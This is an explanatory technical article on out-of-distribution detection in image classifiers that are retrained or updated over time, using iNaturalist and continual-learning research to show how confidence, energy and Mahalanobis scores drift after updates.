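# Out-of-distribution detection in AI models that are updated over time

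## How models signal that an input is unfamiliar, and how models are updated

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection identifies inputs that are unlike anything a machine-learning model learned to handle. Classifiers need it because they assign one of their known labels to every input, even an unfamiliar one. A detector scores each input, and when the score is too low, the system can withhold its answer or refer the input to a person. The usual detectors compute this score from the model itself, so the score can change whenever the model is updated.

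The wildlife-recording platform iNaturalist regularly updates an image classifier that suggests a taxon (a species, or a broader group such as a genus) for volunteers' photographs of plants and animals. The classifier can include a species only when the platform holds at least 100 photos and 60 observations of it, and the platform tries to release a new version every month. In May, iNaturalist (2026) added over 1,300 taxa in one release. An earlier release, version 2.1, which iNaturalist described as covering 71,286 taxa, added the earthworm *Lumbricus rubellus*, and a user commented that worms would no longer all be identified as *Lumbricus terrestris*. But if someone then photographs a third worm species that has too few records to be included, the update has only given the classifier another wrong label to suggest. In the forum thread *New Computer Vision Model Released*, a user described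 one such missing taxon as "more or less 100% misidentified as another species". A useful warning signal would show that the photo fits none of the listed taxa, and would still work after the next release.

An input is in-distribution (ID) for a given version of a model if that version's training covered inputs of its kind, and OOD if it did not. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) separates *semantic shift*, in which new classes appear, from *covariate shift*, in which the inputs look different but the same labels still apply. The unlisted worm is an example of semantic shift, and a listed worm photographed by torchlight is an example of covariate shift. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the example of a vision system that needs a semantic detector to flag a bicycle as an unknown concept and a covariate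 detector to detect that it is now working at night, when the categories may be familiar but accuracy probably drops.

The distinction matters because the two kinds of shift call for different responses. The system should decline to label the bicycle, since every available label is wrong, but a good classifier should still label a night-time photo of a known class correctly. *COOkeD* (2025) therefore counts familiar classes under new conditions as ID, and Yang and colleagues likewise call new classes the main focus of OOD detection. Some benchmarks test this distinction, such as the "full-spectrum" evaluation in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), which adds altered images of known classes to the ID data and so makes ID and OOD inputs harder to separate. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes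 that a change in where a system operates can cause both shifts at once. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that even within one type of shift, the remedy may be to clean up the input, discard it or retrain the model.

### Scores computed from the model

A neural classifier works in two steps. Most of its layers turn the input into a list of numbers, the features, and a last layer turns the features into logits, one raw number per class. The softmax function then converts the logits z₁, z₂ and so on into probabilities that add up to 1:

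pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Three common scores use only these numbers. The table gives their formulas and their values for a two-class model that receives one familiar and one unfamiliar input.

| Score | Formula | Familiar input, logits (8, 0) | Unfamiliar input, logits (1, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | maxₖ pₖ | 0.9997 | 0.62 |
| Entropy | −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ | 0.003 nats | 0.66 nats |
| Energy score | ln Σₖ exp(zₖ) | 8.00 | 1.47 |

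For the unfamiliar input, the exponentials are 2.72 and 1.65, which sum to 4.37. Dividing 2.72 by 4.37 gives the confidence, 0.62, and the logarithm of 4.37 gives the energy score, 1.47. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are, in units called nats. Its maximum for two classes is ln 2, or 0.69, so an entropy of 0.66 means the probabilities are close to an even split. High confidence and a high energy score suggest a familiar input, while high entropy suggests an unfamiliar one. All three scores separate the two inputs here.

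Confidence, entropy and the energy score do not always agree, because confidence and entropy depend only on the differences between logits, while the energy score also depends on their overall level. Adding 5 to every logit raises the energy score by 5 and leaves the other two unchanged. The energy score equals the largest logit minus the logarithm of the confidence. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) proposed the score because it keeps information about the level of the logits that softmax discards. The paper defines energy with a minus sign and then reverses it, so that higher scores go with familiar inputs. Its example uses a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and compares a CIFAR-10 photo with an image from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The classifier's confidence was 1.0 for the CIFAR-10 photo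 and 0.99 for the house number, while the energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

Distance-based detectors stop one step earlier and use the features. During setup the detector runs the training data through the model and records where the features of each class lie. For a new input with features h, the Mahalanobis score is

−minₖ (h − μₖ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μₖ)

where μₖ is the average feature list of class k and C is the covariance matrix, which describes how widely features spread around their class averages. The score is the negative squared distance to the nearest class, with each direction rescaled by its usual spread, so a gap counts for less in a direction where known inputs vary a lot anyway. If C is the identity matrix, this is ordinary squared distance. With class averages at (4, 0) and (0, 4), an input at (4, 1) scores −1 and an input at (1, 1) scores −10. The nearest-neighbour variant drops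 the class averages and takes the mean distance from h to the k closest stored training features, again with a minus sign. Both variants rely on reference data that a particular version of the model produced.

### From score to decision

The system accepts inputs that score above a threshold and flags the rest. With entropy, it flags inputs above the threshold instead. Liu and colleagues choose the threshold from ID data alone, so that a high fraction of known inputs pass. This is convenient because nobody can list in advance what the unknown inputs will be. For example, an engineer could run 1,000 held-out ID images through the model, sort their scores and set the threshold at about the 50th lowest, so that roughly 95% pass. In the two-class example, any energy threshold between 1.47 and 8.00 gets both inputs right.

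Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which requires no threshold. AUROC is the probability that a random ID input scores as more familiar than a random OOD input; 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. For example, if three ID inputs have energy scores of 8, 6 and 3, and two OOD inputs have scores of 4 and 1, the ID input scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding 5 to every score leaves it at 83%, but a threshold kept at 5 would then accept all five inputs instead of two.

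FPR@95 is closer than AUROC to what an operator experiences. It is the share of OOD inputs that the system accepts as familiar when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. A detector can have a high AUROC and still accept many OOD inputs. Liu and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 classifier against six sets of unknown images. With confidence as the score, the average AUROC was 90.9%, but the average FPR@95 was 51.0%. Replacing confidence with the energy score raised the average AUROC by only one point, to 91.9%, but cut the average FPR@95 to 33.0%.

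The size of a confidence score means little unless it is compared with scores for familiar inputs. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) introduced the largest softmax probability as the baseline detector. A classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise, but real digits tended to score higher still, so the AUROC was 90%. Unknown inputs that resemble the training data are harder to detect. For a part-of-speech tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal*, the AUROC was 80% for words from tweets but only 61% for words from weblogs, whose style is closer to newswire.

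Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that choosing a different score would not solve the underlying problem. Low confidence means that the model cannot decide between its known labels, so an ambiguous ID image can receive low confidence while an OOD image receives high confidence. For example, a classifier for cats and dogs may confidently label an airplane as one of the two if the airplane happens to share the features that separate them. Distance-based scores have a similar weakness, because training gives a model no reason to learn features that its own classes do not require. When Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs, the dogs' features overlapped heavily with the cats', and the Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance. That model had not been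 updated, so some of the errors in a frequently updated system would occur even without updates. A fair measurement of the damage from updating therefore has to compare the detector's performance before and after.

### Kinds of update

The most thorough way to update a model is to retrain it from scratch on all the data, old and new, but this can be slow. The base model behind iNaturalist's version 2.1 trained for about nine months on 30 million photos. By the end, its species list was so out of date that iNaturalist decided not to release it and instead used it as a starting point for monthly versions.

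Fine-tuning takes less computation than training from scratch because engineers start from the existing weights (the model's adjustable numbers) and continue training on new data. They can let every weight change or only some. In iNaturalist's *New computer vision model* (2022), the team reported freezing most of the weights and training only the last layer, with perhaps slightly lower accuracy than full training would give. This choice affects some detectors more than others. While the earlier layers stay frozen, a given photo yields the same features in every release, but its logits can change, and so can the confidence, entropy and energy calculated from them. Several versions may also be in use at once. In July, iNaturalist (2026) updated the model in its phone app from version 2.20 directly to a simplified copy of the website's version 2.30. A threshold chosen for one of these versions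 may not work for another.

iNaturalist keeps its old photos and can draw on them each month. Continual learning deals with the harder situation in which one model trains on a sequence of tasks without full access to the earlier data, because storage is limited, privacy rules forbid keeping the data or repeated training on all of it costs too much. ElAraby, Nashed and Paull (2026), in *TOOD*, describe three settings. In class-incremental learning each task brings new classes, the last layer grows to make room for them, and at test time the model receives no hint of which task an input belongs to. In task-incremental learning it does receive that hint. Domain-incremental learning keeps the classes fixed and changes the conditions, as when a classifier of road signs trains first on summer images and then on snow. ElAraby and colleagues study the class-incremental setting because it puts the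 most strain on OOD detection, and most published measurements come from it. A typical experiment splits CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes, or the 100 classes of the related CIFAR-100 into ten tasks of ten. Some models also adapt during use, adjusting themselves to the unlabelled inputs that arrive after release.

### Catastrophic forgetting and replay

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of ability on earlier tasks caused by training on later ones. All the classes share most of the network's weights, and each training step changes those weights to reduce the error on the current data. If those data contain no old classes, the error does not measure any loss of performance on them. The effect is especially direct in class-incremental learning, because the correct answer is always one of the new classes, so training can reduce the error simply by lowering the old classes' logits. Preventing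 all change to the weights would also prevent the model from learning the new classes. This tension between keeping old abilities and learning new ones is usually called the stability-plasticity dilemma (Gupta, Balia and colleagues, 2025, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning*).

A replay buffer is a small stored sample of earlier training data that later training reuses. In its simplest form the model minimises a weighted sum of two losses (a loss is the error measure that training reduces):

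L = α · L(new data) + (1 − α) · L(buffer)

with α between 0 and 1. Gupta and colleagues used a buffer of 2,000 images for CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training images, so at the end of the sequence the buffer had room for about 20 images per class. Methods that store no images constrain the model instead. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) estimates how important each weight was for earlier tasks and penalises changes to the important ones. Learning without forgetting (LwF) penalises the new version when its output probabilities stray from those of the old version.

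Gupta and colleagues compared these methods after ten stages of ten classes each. A model that trained on all the data up to each stage classified 70.5% of test images correctly. Bias correction (BiC), which adds a step that rebalances the logits of old and new classes, reached 45.2%, simple replay 33.7%, LwF 25.6% and EWC 9.1%. EWC's result is lower than the 10% a model would score if it classified the latest ten classes perfectly and the other ninety not at all.

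The usual measure of forgetting for a task covers only known classes. It is the model's best accuracy on the task at any earlier stage minus its accuracy at the end. ElAraby and colleagues define OOD forgetting similarly, as the AUROC for the task's inputs against OOD inputs just after the model has learned the task, minus the same AUROC after the final task. A model could do well on one measure and badly on the other, because accuracy depends on how the known classes rank against each other for a given input, while detection depends on how the scores of known inputs compare with those of unknown ones.

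### A moving line between known and unknown

Each added class also changes what the detector should flag. A photo of *Lumbricus rubellus* was OOD for iNaturalist's classifier before version 2.1 and ID afterwards. ElAraby and colleagues call the boundary "a moving target". Updates can also remove classes. According to iNaturalist's *A new Computer Vision Model (v2.6) including 1,399 new taxa*, the release added 1,399 taxa but the total rose by only 1,111, from 77,276 to 78,387, so 288 taxa must have been removed. Ordinary accuracy is also awkward to compare across versions with different lists, as iNaturalist's *Some thoughts on ML accuracy* points out.

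Researchers handle the shifting boundary between known and unknown classes in two ways, and their results are not interchangeable. Gupta and colleagues treat the classes of later tasks as OOD, so an image from the seventh task counts as unknown until stage seven and as known from then on. This resembles the earthworm case, but the set of unknown inputs shrinks at every stage, so a change in AUROC may partly reflect which classes remain in it. ElAraby and colleagues instead test every version against the same outside image sets, such as textures and house numbers, which share no class with any task. If the AUROC for the first task's images then falls from one version to the next, the change comes from the model, because the first-task images and the outside images are both the same as before.

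## How updates distort confidence, entropy and energy scores

Adding new classes to a classifier enlarges its last layer, so every input gets more logits than before. Training on those classes then raises their logits relative to those of the old classes. Confidence, entropy and the energy score are all computed from the logits, so all three can change for a photo of an old class, even when the classifier still labels it correctly.

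### How training shifts the logits

The last layer computes the logit of class k from the features h:

zₖ = wₖ · h + bₖ

Here wₖ is a list of weights, one per feature, and bₖ is a constant called the bias. Each new class adds its own weights and bias. Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which is −ln p for the correct class. The slope of this loss with respect to logit k is pₖ − 1 if k is the correct class and pₖ otherwise. Each training step moves the logits in the direction opposite to their slopes.

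Suppose a network with two old and two new classes assigns the probabilities (0.3, 0.2, 0.4, 0.1) to a training image of the third class. The slopes of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits are (0.3, 0.2, −0.6, 0.1), so a gradient step raises the third logit and lowers the other three. Training on any image of a new class lowers the old classes' logits in this way. The step changes weights and biases that apply to all inputs, so the old classes' logits tend to fall for old images as well.

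A replay buffer supplies images that raise the old logits again, but far fewer per class than the new classes have. In the last stage of a ten-stage CIFAR-100 experiment with a buffer of 2,000 images, the network sees 500 training images for each of the ten new classes and about 22 for each of the ninety old ones. In *Class-incremental learning*, Masana, Liu and colleagues (2020) examined the last layer of a network trained under these conditions with iCaRL, a widely used method that combines replay with learning without forgetting. They found that the latest tasks had the largest biases and weights. This produces a tendency to choose classes from the most recent task, which they call task-recency bias.

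Two corrections for this bias are so simple that they suggest much of it is in the last layer. *Large Scale Incremental Learning* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced bias correction (BiC), which replaces each new-class logit z with αz + β, using the same α and β for all new classes, and leaves the old logits unchanged. *Maintaining Discrimination and Fairness in Class Incremental Learning* (Zhao, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) introduced weight aligning (WA), which shrinks the new classes' weights until their average size matches that of the old ones. If the new weights are twice as large on average, WA halves the new logits. Both methods aim to improve classification, but they also matter for detection because they change the logits from which a detector computes its score.

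Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, fine-tuned classifiers on only some of the classes they already knew, then tested them on the rest. In one example, accuracy on the absent classes fell from about 23% to about 3%, but the features had not deteriorated. When the researchers ignored the last layer and assigned each image to the class with the nearest average features, accuracy on the absent classes was higher after fine-tuning than before. The network could also still tell the absent classes apart when it had to choose only among them. The absent classes' logits had become too low relative to those of the other classes, and adding one constant to all the absent classes' logits recovered the lost accuracy.

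That experiment added no new classes, and Mai and colleagues measured accuracy, not OOD detection. The result also depended on training settings. The Adam optimiser, a common alternative to plain gradient descent, did noticeable damage unless the researchers chose its settings carefully. Still, the experiment shows how a network can keep most of what it learned about its old classes while their logits fall relative to those of the other classes.

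The drop lowers accuracy only if it is large enough to change the predicted label. If an old class's logit leads by 8 before an update and by 2 afterwards, the label stays the same. The loss function also doesn't fix the overall level of the logits, because it depends only on the differences between them. ElAraby and colleagues similarly point out that replay, which rehearses stored images, preserves the order of the old classes' logits but doesn't constrain their absolute size. The energy score can therefore drift even when a method succeeds at the task it was designed for.

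### The two-class example after an update

Suppose the two-class classifier from the previous section learns two more classes and then receives the same familiar and unfamiliar inputs again. This example uses illustrative numbers to show how the update can affect a detector.

| | Familiar, before | Unfamiliar, before | Familiar, after | Unfamiliar, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | (8, 0) | (1, 0.5) | (3, 0, 1, 1) | (1, 0.5, 4, 1) |
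| Confidence | 0.9997 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Entropy | 0.003 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Energy score | 8.00 | 1.47 | 3.28 | 4.12 |

The familiar input still has its largest logit in the first position, so the classifier still labels it correctly and an accuracy test would show no loss. But the unfamiliar input now has a logit of 4 for the third class. Its exponentials are 2.72, 1.65, 54.60 and 2.72, which sum to 61.68. Dividing 54.60 by 61.68 gives the confidence, 0.89, and the logarithm of 61.68 gives the energy score, 4.12. The unfamiliar input now has higher confidence, lower entropy and a higher energy score than the familiar one, so all three scores wrongly rank it as the more familiar of the two.

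The order reversed only because the familiar input's score fell and a new class also responded strongly to the unfamiliar input. If the familiar input had kept its old logits and become (8, 0, 1, 1), its energy score would still be 8.00, well above the unfamiliar input's 4.12. If the new classes had responded weakly to the unfamiliar input, giving (1, 0.5, 0, 0), that input's energy score would be 1.85, well below the familiar input's 3.28. Confidence and entropy would also have ranked the pair correctly in both cases.

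### What the number of classes does by itself

Some of the change has nothing to do with bias towards recent classes. Entropy is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly, as *Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022) notes. With K classes, each probability is then 1/K, and the entropy is

−K · (1/K) · ln(1/K) = ln K

The maximum entropy is 0.69 for 2 classes, 2.30 for 10 and 4.61 for 100. A threshold of 0.70 would therefore never flag anything with 2 classes, but with 100 it could flag inputs that the model classifies with fairly high confidence. For example, if the model gives its first choice a probability of 0.9 and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over the other classes, the entropy is 0.33 with 2 classes, 0.54 with 10 and 0.78 with 100. Only the last exceeds the threshold, although the confidence is the same in all three cases.

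Dividing entropy by ln K keeps its maximum at 1 for any number of classes K, but a fixed threshold still corresponds to a different confidence level as K changes. A prediction that gives one class a probability of 0.9 and spreads the rest evenly has a normalized entropy of 0.47 with 2 classes, 0.24 with 10 and 0.17 with 100.

Confidence and energy scores also shift as classes are added. The lowest possible confidence with K classes is 1/K, which falls from 0.5 with two classes to 0.01 with a hundred. If all the logits are zero, the energy score is ln K, so an uninformative output gets a higher score in a model with more classes. Each added class adds a positive term to the sum of exponentials, so the energy score can fall after an update only if logits for the old classes fall.

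The size of this effect depends on how much the update lengthens the list of classes. Going from 2 classes to 10 raises the entropy ceiling by 1.61. When iNaturalist's list grew from 77,276 to 78,387 taxa in version 2.6, the ceiling rose by only 0.014. For a system with very many classes, a monthly release barely raises the ceiling, although it can still change the logits.

More classes can also make detection harder in a way that no adjustment for K removes. Huang and Li (2021), in *MOS*, trained classifiers on subsets of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, and used confidence to detect OOD inputs. The FPR@95 rose from 17.34% with 50 classes to 76.94% with 1,000. Each classifier learned all its classes at once, so a system that grows from 50 to 1,000 classes could lose much of its detection ability even if its engineers retrained it from scratch on all the data at each update.

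A fair test of the damage from updating in stages compares the updated model with one trained on all the data. *OpenCIL* (Miao, Pang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for OOD detection in class-incremental learning, includes this comparison. Four detectors did increasingly worse on a model updated with iCaRL than on a model trained on all the data, so the number of classes cannot explain the whole decline.

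### Measuring the confidence gap

ElAraby and colleagues call the difference in scores between classes learned early and classes learned recently the "confidence gap". They trained a network with iCaRL on CIFAR-10 in five tasks of two classes, and after each task they measured the energy score of images from the first task. The mean fell from about 18 after the first task to about 6 after the last, while the OOD images stayed between 6 and 8. AUROC for the first task fell by 35 points, even though accuracy on it remained high.

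The full distributions of scores are more informative than the means. Over the five tasks, the scores of known images drifted down towards the OOD scores, which hardly moved. By the end the two overlapped almost entirely, both for OOD images that resemble CIFAR-10 photos and for very different ones such as handwritten digits. The two-class example is harsher because the unfamiliar input's score also rises.

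First-task scores also fell into the OOD range with the three other continual-learning methods that ElAraby and colleagues plotted, and at some stages the typical OOD image scored higher than the typical first-task image. The gap was smaller with WA, which rescales the new classes' weights after each round of training. This fits the explanation that a drift in the level of the logits causes the gap.

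In a trained image network, it is hard to separate this drift from manifold crowding, in which new classes fill up the feature space. ElAraby and colleagues therefore built an artificial problem in which the classes were sixteen fixed, well-separated clusters of points on a sphere, with the OOD points at the centre. A small network learned the clusters two at a time. After eight tasks, the energy from the newest task's logits was about 18 units higher than the energy from the first task's. They ran the experiment only once, so the exact size of the gap means little, but the result shows that a large gap can appear even when the data don't change and the classes don't overlap.

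#### Confidence after forgetting

Confidence scores also differ between tasks. In *DATS*, Serra and Buettner (2025) found that average confidence at the end of training was clearly higher on the most recent task than on earlier ones, on both datasets.

However, confidence can drop and still be high. Yun, Choi and Han (2026), in *MT-CC*, followed images from the first task through a whole sequence of updates and recorded the network's accuracy and confidence on them. Tiny-ImageNet, the third dataset in the table, contains small photos in 200 classes.

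| First-task images | Accuracy, after first task | Accuracy, after last task | Confidence, after first task | Confidence, after last task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.8% | 20.4% | 96.1% | 91.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.6% | 30.8% | 92.6% | 75.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 70.6% | 4.7% | 88.5% | 69.8% |

On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 78 points and confidence by less than 5. Confidence fell so little because it is the largest probability the network assigns to any class. When a new class overtakes the correct one, confidence can be as high for the wrong label as it was for the right one. Average confidence alone would therefore give little sign that the network now mislabels four out of five of these images.

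Yun and colleagues also found that when a network was trained in stages, a wide lead of its first choice over its second became a poor sign of reliability. They measured overconfidence by the temperature, the number that the logits are divided by to make confidence match accuracy. A higher temperature means more overconfidence. In a network trained on all of CIFAR-100 at once, the temperature was close to 2 whether the lead was narrow or wide. In the network trained in stages, it rose from 1.58 for the predictions with the narrowest lead to 3.82 for those with the widest.

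These results show that some images of old classes get low scores and can be mistaken for unknown ones, while others get high scores with a wrong label, so a detector based on confidence will accept them as known. Whether this counts as a detection failure is debatable, since the images do belong to known classes. Aljundi, Olmeda Reino and colleagues (2021) address the question in *Continual Novelty Detection* by sorting test images into three groups: images of known classes that the model labels correctly, images that it labelled correctly when it first learned their class but now gets wrong, and images of classes it has never learned. A system might reasonably flag an image from the second group, because the label it gives would be wrong. When ElAraby and colleagues compute AUROC, they count every image of a learned class as ID, including forgotten ones.

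#### Unfamiliar inputs and the newest classes

Neither *DATS* nor *MT-CC* measured confidence on OOD inputs, so their results cannot show how confidence on old classes compares with confidence on unknown ones. To make that comparison, Miao and colleagues trained iCaRL on CIFAR-100 in stages and plotted its average confidence on test images of each class and on six sets of OOD images, including house numbers, textures and photos of places.

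Images of old classes often received less confidence than OOD images. The curves also show that the network was considerably more confident when it put an OOD image into one of the newest classes than when it put one into an old class. Both problems grew as the network learned more classes. Miao and colleagues attribute the second problem to the large number of new-class images in each round of training, the same imbalance that produces task-recency bias.

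The curves are averages, so they don't show how many images the detector would rank wrongly. But they closely match the two-class example, in which the model becomes less confident on the familiar input and its output for a recently learned class is too high on the unfamiliar one.

He and Zhu (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection In Unsupervised Continual Learning*, had already proposed two causes for the shrinking difference between ID and OOD confidence. One is the bias towards new classes, which raises the output for known and unknown inputs alike. The other is that many continual-learning methods try to prevent forgetting by restricting how far the network may change, which lowers its confidence compared with ordinary training. They tested the first cause by dividing each logit by the size of its class's weights. On CIFAR-100 in twenty tasks of five classes, with the classes of the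 next task as OOD, this raised the AUROC of the confidence score from 67.9% to 70.8%. The gain suggests that bias in the last layer causes part of the problem, though most of the errors remain.

#### Confidence or energy

Confidence does not consistently hold up better than the energy score under updates, even though only the energy score depends on the overall level of the logits. ElAraby and colleagues tested both scores on CIFAR-10 and averaged the AUROC over all stages. With dark experience replay (DER), a replay method that does not control the level of the logits, confidence reached 69.0% and the energy score 61.2%. With WA, the energy score did better, at 78.1% compared with 74.2% for confidence. He and Zhu found that the energy score outperformed confidence by two to three points whether each task had 5, 10 or 20 classes.

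The energy score's advantage in a fixed model can disappear after updates, depending on how engineers train the new version. Switching to confidence does not always solve the problem, because training on new classes also changes the differences between logits.

### Out-of-date thresholds and lost rankings

An update can leave a detector with a threshold that no longer fits, or it can destroy the ranking that any threshold depends on. Both cause false alarms on familiar inputs, and an operator who sees only the alarms may not be able to tell which has happened.

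Suppose the system in the two-class example accepts inputs with an energy score above 5. Before the update, it correctly accepts the familiar input, which scores 8.00, and flags the unfamiliar one, which scores 1.47. After the milder update, in which the new classes hardly respond to the unfamiliar input, the scores become 3.28 and 1.85, so the system flags both. The familiar input still scores higher, so lowering the threshold to 2.5 separates them again.

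In the harsher update, the familiar input scores 3.28 and the unfamiliar one scores 4.12, so no single threshold classifies both correctly. A threshold of 5 again flags both, producing the same false alarm as before. Lowering it to 3 stops the false alarm, but the system then accepts the unfamiliar input too. A threshold of 4 is worse still, because it flags the familiar input and accepts the unfamiliar one.

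With thousands of inputs the choice is less stark, because the distributions overlap only partly and the operator can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. The worse the ranking, the more errors the operator has to accept. In the iCaRL experiment of ElAraby and colleagues, any threshold chosen when first-task images scored around 18 would probably have rejected most of them once they scored around 6. Lowering it enough to readmit them would also have admitted many of the OOD images, which scored between 6 and 8. AUROC fell by 35 points, so the ranking itself had deteriorated.

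AUROC can therefore help tell the two problems apart. If engineers run the same known and unknown images through the old and new versions and AUROC stays the same while the share of accepted images changes, the problem is probably the threshold. If AUROC falls, a new threshold will not restore the earlier performance. Engineers need the old version's result because the ranking may have been bad before the update. When Li and colleagues trained a small network on only cars and trucks, its confidence was nearly the same on pictures of dogs as on the trucks.

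#### Who bears the cost of a new threshold

Resetting a threshold is harder when old and new classes have different scores. The threshold is usually set to accept 95% of known inputs. If the engineers no longer have the old data, they may have to set it using images of the newest classes, which tend to score highest. The system would then flag far more than 5% of images from the old classes as out-of-distribution.

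Using test images from every class solves only part of this problem. Suppose a model has learned five tasks of equal size and the threshold accepts 95% of all known inputs. The rejected 5% will come mainly from the lowest-scoring task. If they all come from the first task, which supplies a fifth of the inputs, the system rejects 25% of that task's images while still meeting its overall target. With ten tasks, the figure could reach 50%. Aljundi and colleagues therefore report detection separately for the most recent stage and for earlier stages, along with a combined figure.

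A system could also use a different threshold for each group of classes. In the harsher version of the example, the classifier puts the familiar input in an old class and the unfamiliar one in a new class. If members of the new class usually score around 8, a threshold of 6 for new classes and 3 for old ones would handle both inputs correctly. This recalibrates the scores group by group, so it depends on the classifier choosing the right group. An old image that the network now confidently assigns to a new class would have to pass the higher threshold, and an unfamiliar input assigned to an old class would only have to pass the lower one.

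## How updates distort distance-based detection

Distance-based detectors use a network's features rather than its last layer, so the confidence gap between old and new classes does not affect them directly. But they compare each input with records that an earlier version of the network may have produced. An update can cause feature drift, which moves familiar inputs away from those records. It can also cause manifold crowding, in which new classes fill the parts of feature space where unfamiliar inputs used to be easy to detect. Both problems lower the AUROC, but they need different fixes.

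### What the detectors store

The Mahalanobis detector uses the same covariance matrix for every class. This assumes that the features of each class form a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud and that the clouds differ only in position (*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, 2025). With 100 classes and 64 features, the detector stores 6,400 numbers for the class averages and 4,096 for the covariance matrix.

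The nearest-neighbour detector assumes nothing about how the features are distributed, but it has to store the features of each training image. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-100, that would be 3.2 million numbers. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Continual Learning*, Udayangani, Salim and colleagues (2026) consider both detectors a poor fit for systems that keep no old data, because the detectors typically need the full training set. A system could save the averages or features and then delete the images, but without the images it could not recompute the averages or features after the next update.

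### Feature drift

The first section's example had two classes with averages at (4, 0) and (0, 4), a familiar input at (4, 1) and an unfamiliar one at (1, 1). Suppose an update shifts every feature list by (−2, 2). The familiar input moves to (2, 3) and the unfamiliar one to (−1, 3).

| Mahalanobis score | Familiar input | Unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | −1 | −10 |
| After the update, old class averages | −5 | −2 |
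| After the update, recomputed averages | −1 | −10 |

With the old averages, the detector ranks the unfamiliar input as more familiar than the familiar one. But the network can still separate the two inputs as well as before, and recomputing the averages restores both scores exactly.

In real drift, classes move in different directions and their clouds change shape. If a cloud becomes twice as wide in every direction, the old covariance matrix makes typical squared distances four times too large, even when the average is right. The length of the feature vectors can change too. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) found that the Mahalanobis detector's performance varied greatly across models, and they linked this to variations in vector length. Dividing each vector by its length consistently improved detection across 44 models. They compared separate models, not successive versions of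 one, but the result suggests that a detector could perform differently after retraining even if its statistics are recomputed.

*EFC++* (2025) gives an idea of how much stale statistics can reduce accuracy. This class-incremental method stores no old images and rehearses old classes from their averages and covariances. The paper also tests it with true statistics, which require the old images. The table shows classification accuracy on a subset of ImageNet.

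| Class averages | Covariances | Accuracy, 10 steps | Accuracy, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored, never updated | Stored | 53.0% | 39.1% |
| Corrected by estimate | Stored | 53.9% | 40.9% |
| True | Stored | 56.1% | 49.7% |
| True | True | 55.7% | 50.1% |

Over 20 steps, stale statistics lowered accuracy by 11 points, and nearly all of the loss came from the averages. The estimated correction recovered less than two of those points. A detector might depend more on the covariances than this classifier did, because it uses the distance itself and not just the nearest class.

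### Manifold crowding

Now suppose the old features stay the same and the network learns a third class whose average is at (0, 0). The familiar input still scores −1, but the unfamiliar input at (1, 1) now scores −2 instead of −10. With a threshold of −5, the detector used to flag the unfamiliar input but now accepts it.

If the old averages and the covariance matrix stay the same, adding a class can never lower an input's Mahalanobis score, because the score depends on the distance to the nearest class, and a new class can't increase that distance. Scores rise little for familiar inputs, which are already close to their own class, but can rise a lot for unfamiliar ones. This crowding therefore tends to let unknown inputs through, while stale statistics tend to cause false alarms on known inputs.

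ElAraby and colleagues looked for crowding in a network trained with iCaRL on the five CIFAR-10 tasks. After each task, they measured the distance from every OOD image to the nearest known image in feature space. The median distance fell by about 28%, from 2.20 to 1.59. In a two-dimensional map of the features, photos of house numbers lay at the edge after the first task but among the known clusters after the last.

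Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two versions of a network arrange the same images, showed little drift in the features of old classes. ElAraby and colleagues conclude that new classes had taken up the space, not that old ones had moved. But CKA is unaffected by any shift, rotation or uniform rescaling of the whole feature space, so it would show no drift in the earlier example, where a shift made the stored averages useless. If an update shrank all features by 28%, the distances would also fall by 28% without any crowding. Comparing these distances with those between known images would help rule this out.

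The measurement also lacks a comparison with a network trained on all ten classes at once, so some of the crowding may come from the larger number of classes rather than from training on them in stages.

To study crowding separately, ElAraby and colleagues reused their artificial problem with sixteen clusters on a sphere, but kept the last layer fixed and forced the clusters to overlap. AUROC fell to about 50%, and adjusting the scores task by task recovered essentially nothing. This was a single run of an extreme case, but if known and unknown inputs have the same features, no score computed from those features can separate them.

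They also tried normalising distances in trained networks, dividing the distance to the nearest class average by the distances typical of that task. The average AUROC fell by 0.76 points. Crowding would explain the failure, because an unfamiliar input that lies close to a new class is close even by that class's standard, so normalising does not push it away. But the adjustment would also fail if distances were already comparable between tasks, so the result alone does not prove that crowding was the cause.

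### Why the Mahalanobis detector did better with iCaRL

Gupta and colleagues tested 14 detectors on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, treating the classes of later tasks as OOD. The Mahalanobis detector was among the weakest with almost every continual-learning method. The benchmark adds each new task's statistics without recomputing those of earlier tasks, so both stale statistics and crowding affect the detector.

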